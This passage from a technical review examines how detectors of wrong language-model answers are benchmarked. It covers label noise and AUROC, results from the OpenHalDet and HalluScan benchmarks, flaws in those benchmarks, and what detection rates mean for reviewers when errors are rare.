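Most large tests use a program or another language model to mark the answers. Datta and colleagues counted an answer to their factual questions as right if it contained the reference answer. They checked 750 marks by hand and found more than 95% correct in English and more than 88% in the other languages.

Labels that are 95% accurate can still be poor when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the marker mislabels 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. It then labels 95 answers as wrong, and half of those are actually right. If a is the share of answers labelled wrong that are right, b is the share labelled right that are wrong, and the marker's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score, then

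measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

A detector with a true AUROC of 90 would appear to score 70, or 86 if half of the answers were wrong. A person should therefore check a sample from each label separately, because overall accuracy can be high even when many of the answers labeled as errors are correct.

Mistakes in the labels can also favour one detector. If the judge model tends to mark long answers as wrong, a probe trained on its labels can learn to flag long answers and then score higher in the test because the test labels have the same bias. A detector that wasn't trained on those labels doesn't have this advantage.

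### Sixteen detectors under one protocol

*OpenHalDet*, published in June 2026, gives each detector the same responses and labels. The table shows AUROC × 100, averaged over the paper's 17 datasets. Self-evaluation asks the model whether its answer is correct. MIND is a small neural network that reads the last layer's hidden states, and ICR Probe tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer.

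| Detector | Extra responses | Trained on marked answers | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1, short | no | 57.99 | 63.78 | 59.52 | 61.83 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | no | 67.19 | 69.72 | 71.77 | 70.59 |
| Perplexity | 0 | no | 66.35 | 73.19 | 64.84 | 68.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | 5 | no | 67.86 | 69.59 | 62.48 | 62.21 |
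| Semantic entropy | 5 | no | 62.06 | 60.28 | 58.75 | 58.41 |
| EigenScore | 5 | no | 65.07 | 62.25 | 60.87 | 61.29 |
| ICR Probe | 0 | yes | 58.73 | 61.09 | 58.66 | 59.33 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | yes | 74.53 | 78.42 | 75.68 | 73.29 |
| MIND | 0 | yes | 75.45 | 75.72 | 74.20 | 75.67 |

SAPLMA or MIND scores highest for every model, four to six points above the best detector that needs no training. In a timing test with Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity and SAPLMA took under 5 seconds per 100 examples, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy took over 440 seconds.

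But unlike the sampling detectors, the probes had the advantage of training on 60% of each dataset. They were then tested on another part of the same dataset, where question-side shortcuts work best. The original MIND trains without human labels, but this version uses the benchmark's labels. EigenScore reads hidden states without learning from labels, and it does no better than SelfCheckGPT. ICR Probe shows that using both hidden states and labels doesn't guarantee a good result either. Datta and colleagues also report that internal-state detectors beat sampling ones, but again only the internal-state detectors were trained.

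The timing test gives limited evidence about performance with few labels. It used at most 100 examples per dataset, which leaves about 60 for training and 20 for testing. SAPLMA averaged 58.3 over four datasets, compared with 72.5 on the same datasets at full size. LN-Entropy, a sampling score, rose from 70.1 to 81.5. Because LN-Entropy requires no training, its rise shows how unreliable results from 20 test answers are, so the size of SAPLMA's drop is also uncertain.

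Several other features of the benchmark make its smaller differences hard to trust:

- GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and the paper reports no human check of them. It also judged the computer code, although running the code would have been a more direct test.
- The benchmark chooses the direction of each score on the test set, and none of its AUROCs for individual datasets falls below 50. On the 33 HumanEval answers from Llama-3.2-3B, random scores would average about 59 under this rule.
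- HaloScope has identical AUROCs, to two decimals, for the two Llama models on nine of the 17 datasets. Two different models are very unlikely to produce that, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.
- With Qwen3-8B, LN-Entropy has the same AUROC as perplexity on 13 datasets. The program falls back on the first response's token probabilities when those of the samples are missing, so this "sampling" score probably used no samples there.

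No detector in *OpenHalDet* combines a trained probe with disagreement between sampled answers, so the benchmark does not test version D. The benchmark supports using a trained probe when labels from the same kind of questions are available. It does not show whether several paths would improve that probe.

HalluScan, published in May 2026, offers only a limited check because none of its six detectors uses hidden states. Cherif found an AUROC of 0.688 for self-evaluation, 0.638 for agreement between five answers and 0.527 for semantic entropy after reversing its direction. Semantic entropy also scores lower than self-evaluation for all four models in *OpenHalDet*. However, Cherif describes self-evaluation in one place as a rating that the model gives itself and in another as a measure of similarity between responses, so it isn't clear what the 0.688 measures.

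As with BEACON's pooled score, a detector can raise those figures by recognising the dataset, because error rates ranged from 2.5% on ARC-Challenge to 93% on TruthfulQA. Predicting errors from the dataset alone would give an AUROC of about 0.91, well above all six detectors.

### From AUROC to useful flags

Flags are less useful when errors are rare, but AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Suppose 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 10% of the right answers. It flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones, so about 30% of its 135 flags are correct. At two minutes per flag, it would take a reviewer four and a half hours to find those 40 errors.

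The same detector looks very different at the error rates in HalluScan:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Correct flags | Errors among the answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (ARC-Challenge) | 17% | 0.6% |
| 5% (the example above) | 30% | 1.2% |
| 74% (Natural Questions) | 96% | 39% |
| 93% (TruthfulQA) | 99% | 75% |

If its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 93. The highest overall average AUROC in *OpenHalDet* is 78.42. Under the same assumption, a detector at that level would catch only about 43% of errors while flagging 10% of right answers. If 5% of answers were wrong, fewer than one in five of its flags would be correct.

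Accuracy and F1 can mislead here as well. When 5% of answers are wrong, the detector in the example is right 89.5% of the time, while one that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Cherif reports that thresholds chosen on datasets with many errors, then applied to a different dataset, gave F1 scores of 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.85 on TruthfulQA. Flagging every answer would score 0.85 and 0.96 respectively.

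A more practical measure is how many errors a detector catches when it flags only as many answers as reviewers can check, at the error rate expected in use. If the test set has a higher share of errors than real traffic, the builder can reweight the right and wrong answers to match. The builder should set the threshold for flagging using recent answers in the intended subject.

### Models that reveal only their answers

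Most of this evidence comes from open models of modest size. HalluScan tests models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and *OpenHalDet* mainly tests models with 3 to 14 billion. Seo and colleagues, Datta and colleagues, and a smaller part of *OpenHalDet*'s tests include models with up to 70 billion.

The ranking of detectors can change with model size. On the seven datasets that *OpenHalDet* ran with both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT averaged 70.2 on the smaller model, ahead of stated confidence at 68.5. On the larger model, stated confidence was ahead, by 70.7 to 64.5. MIND still led both on the larger model, with 79.6. This is only one pair of models, but it is a reason to retest detectors before choosing one for a much larger model.

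If a provider returns only text, a builder can still compare A and C. The builder can collect repeats, paraphrases and stated confidence through an API, and train a classifier on marked answers to combine them. Because the computation behind each response is hidden, the builder should compare A and C at equal cost, including any reasoning tokens that the provider bills but doesn't show. The builder should also record the model version and repeat the test when it changes.

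B and D are impossible with the closed model's hidden states. A builder can instead use Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe with an open model, and test whether the open model's hidden states add anything to A and C. A gain would show that the open model is useful, but not what the closed model's hidden states contain.

Comparing reasoning paths is also harder if the provider returns only a summary of the reasoning. Two summaries may contradict each other because the summariser made a mistake, or agree because it left out the step where the paths differed. The builder can instead ask the model to write its steps in the visible answer. Those steps may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but the builder can still test whether contradictions in them predict wrong answers, which may be enough for the detector.
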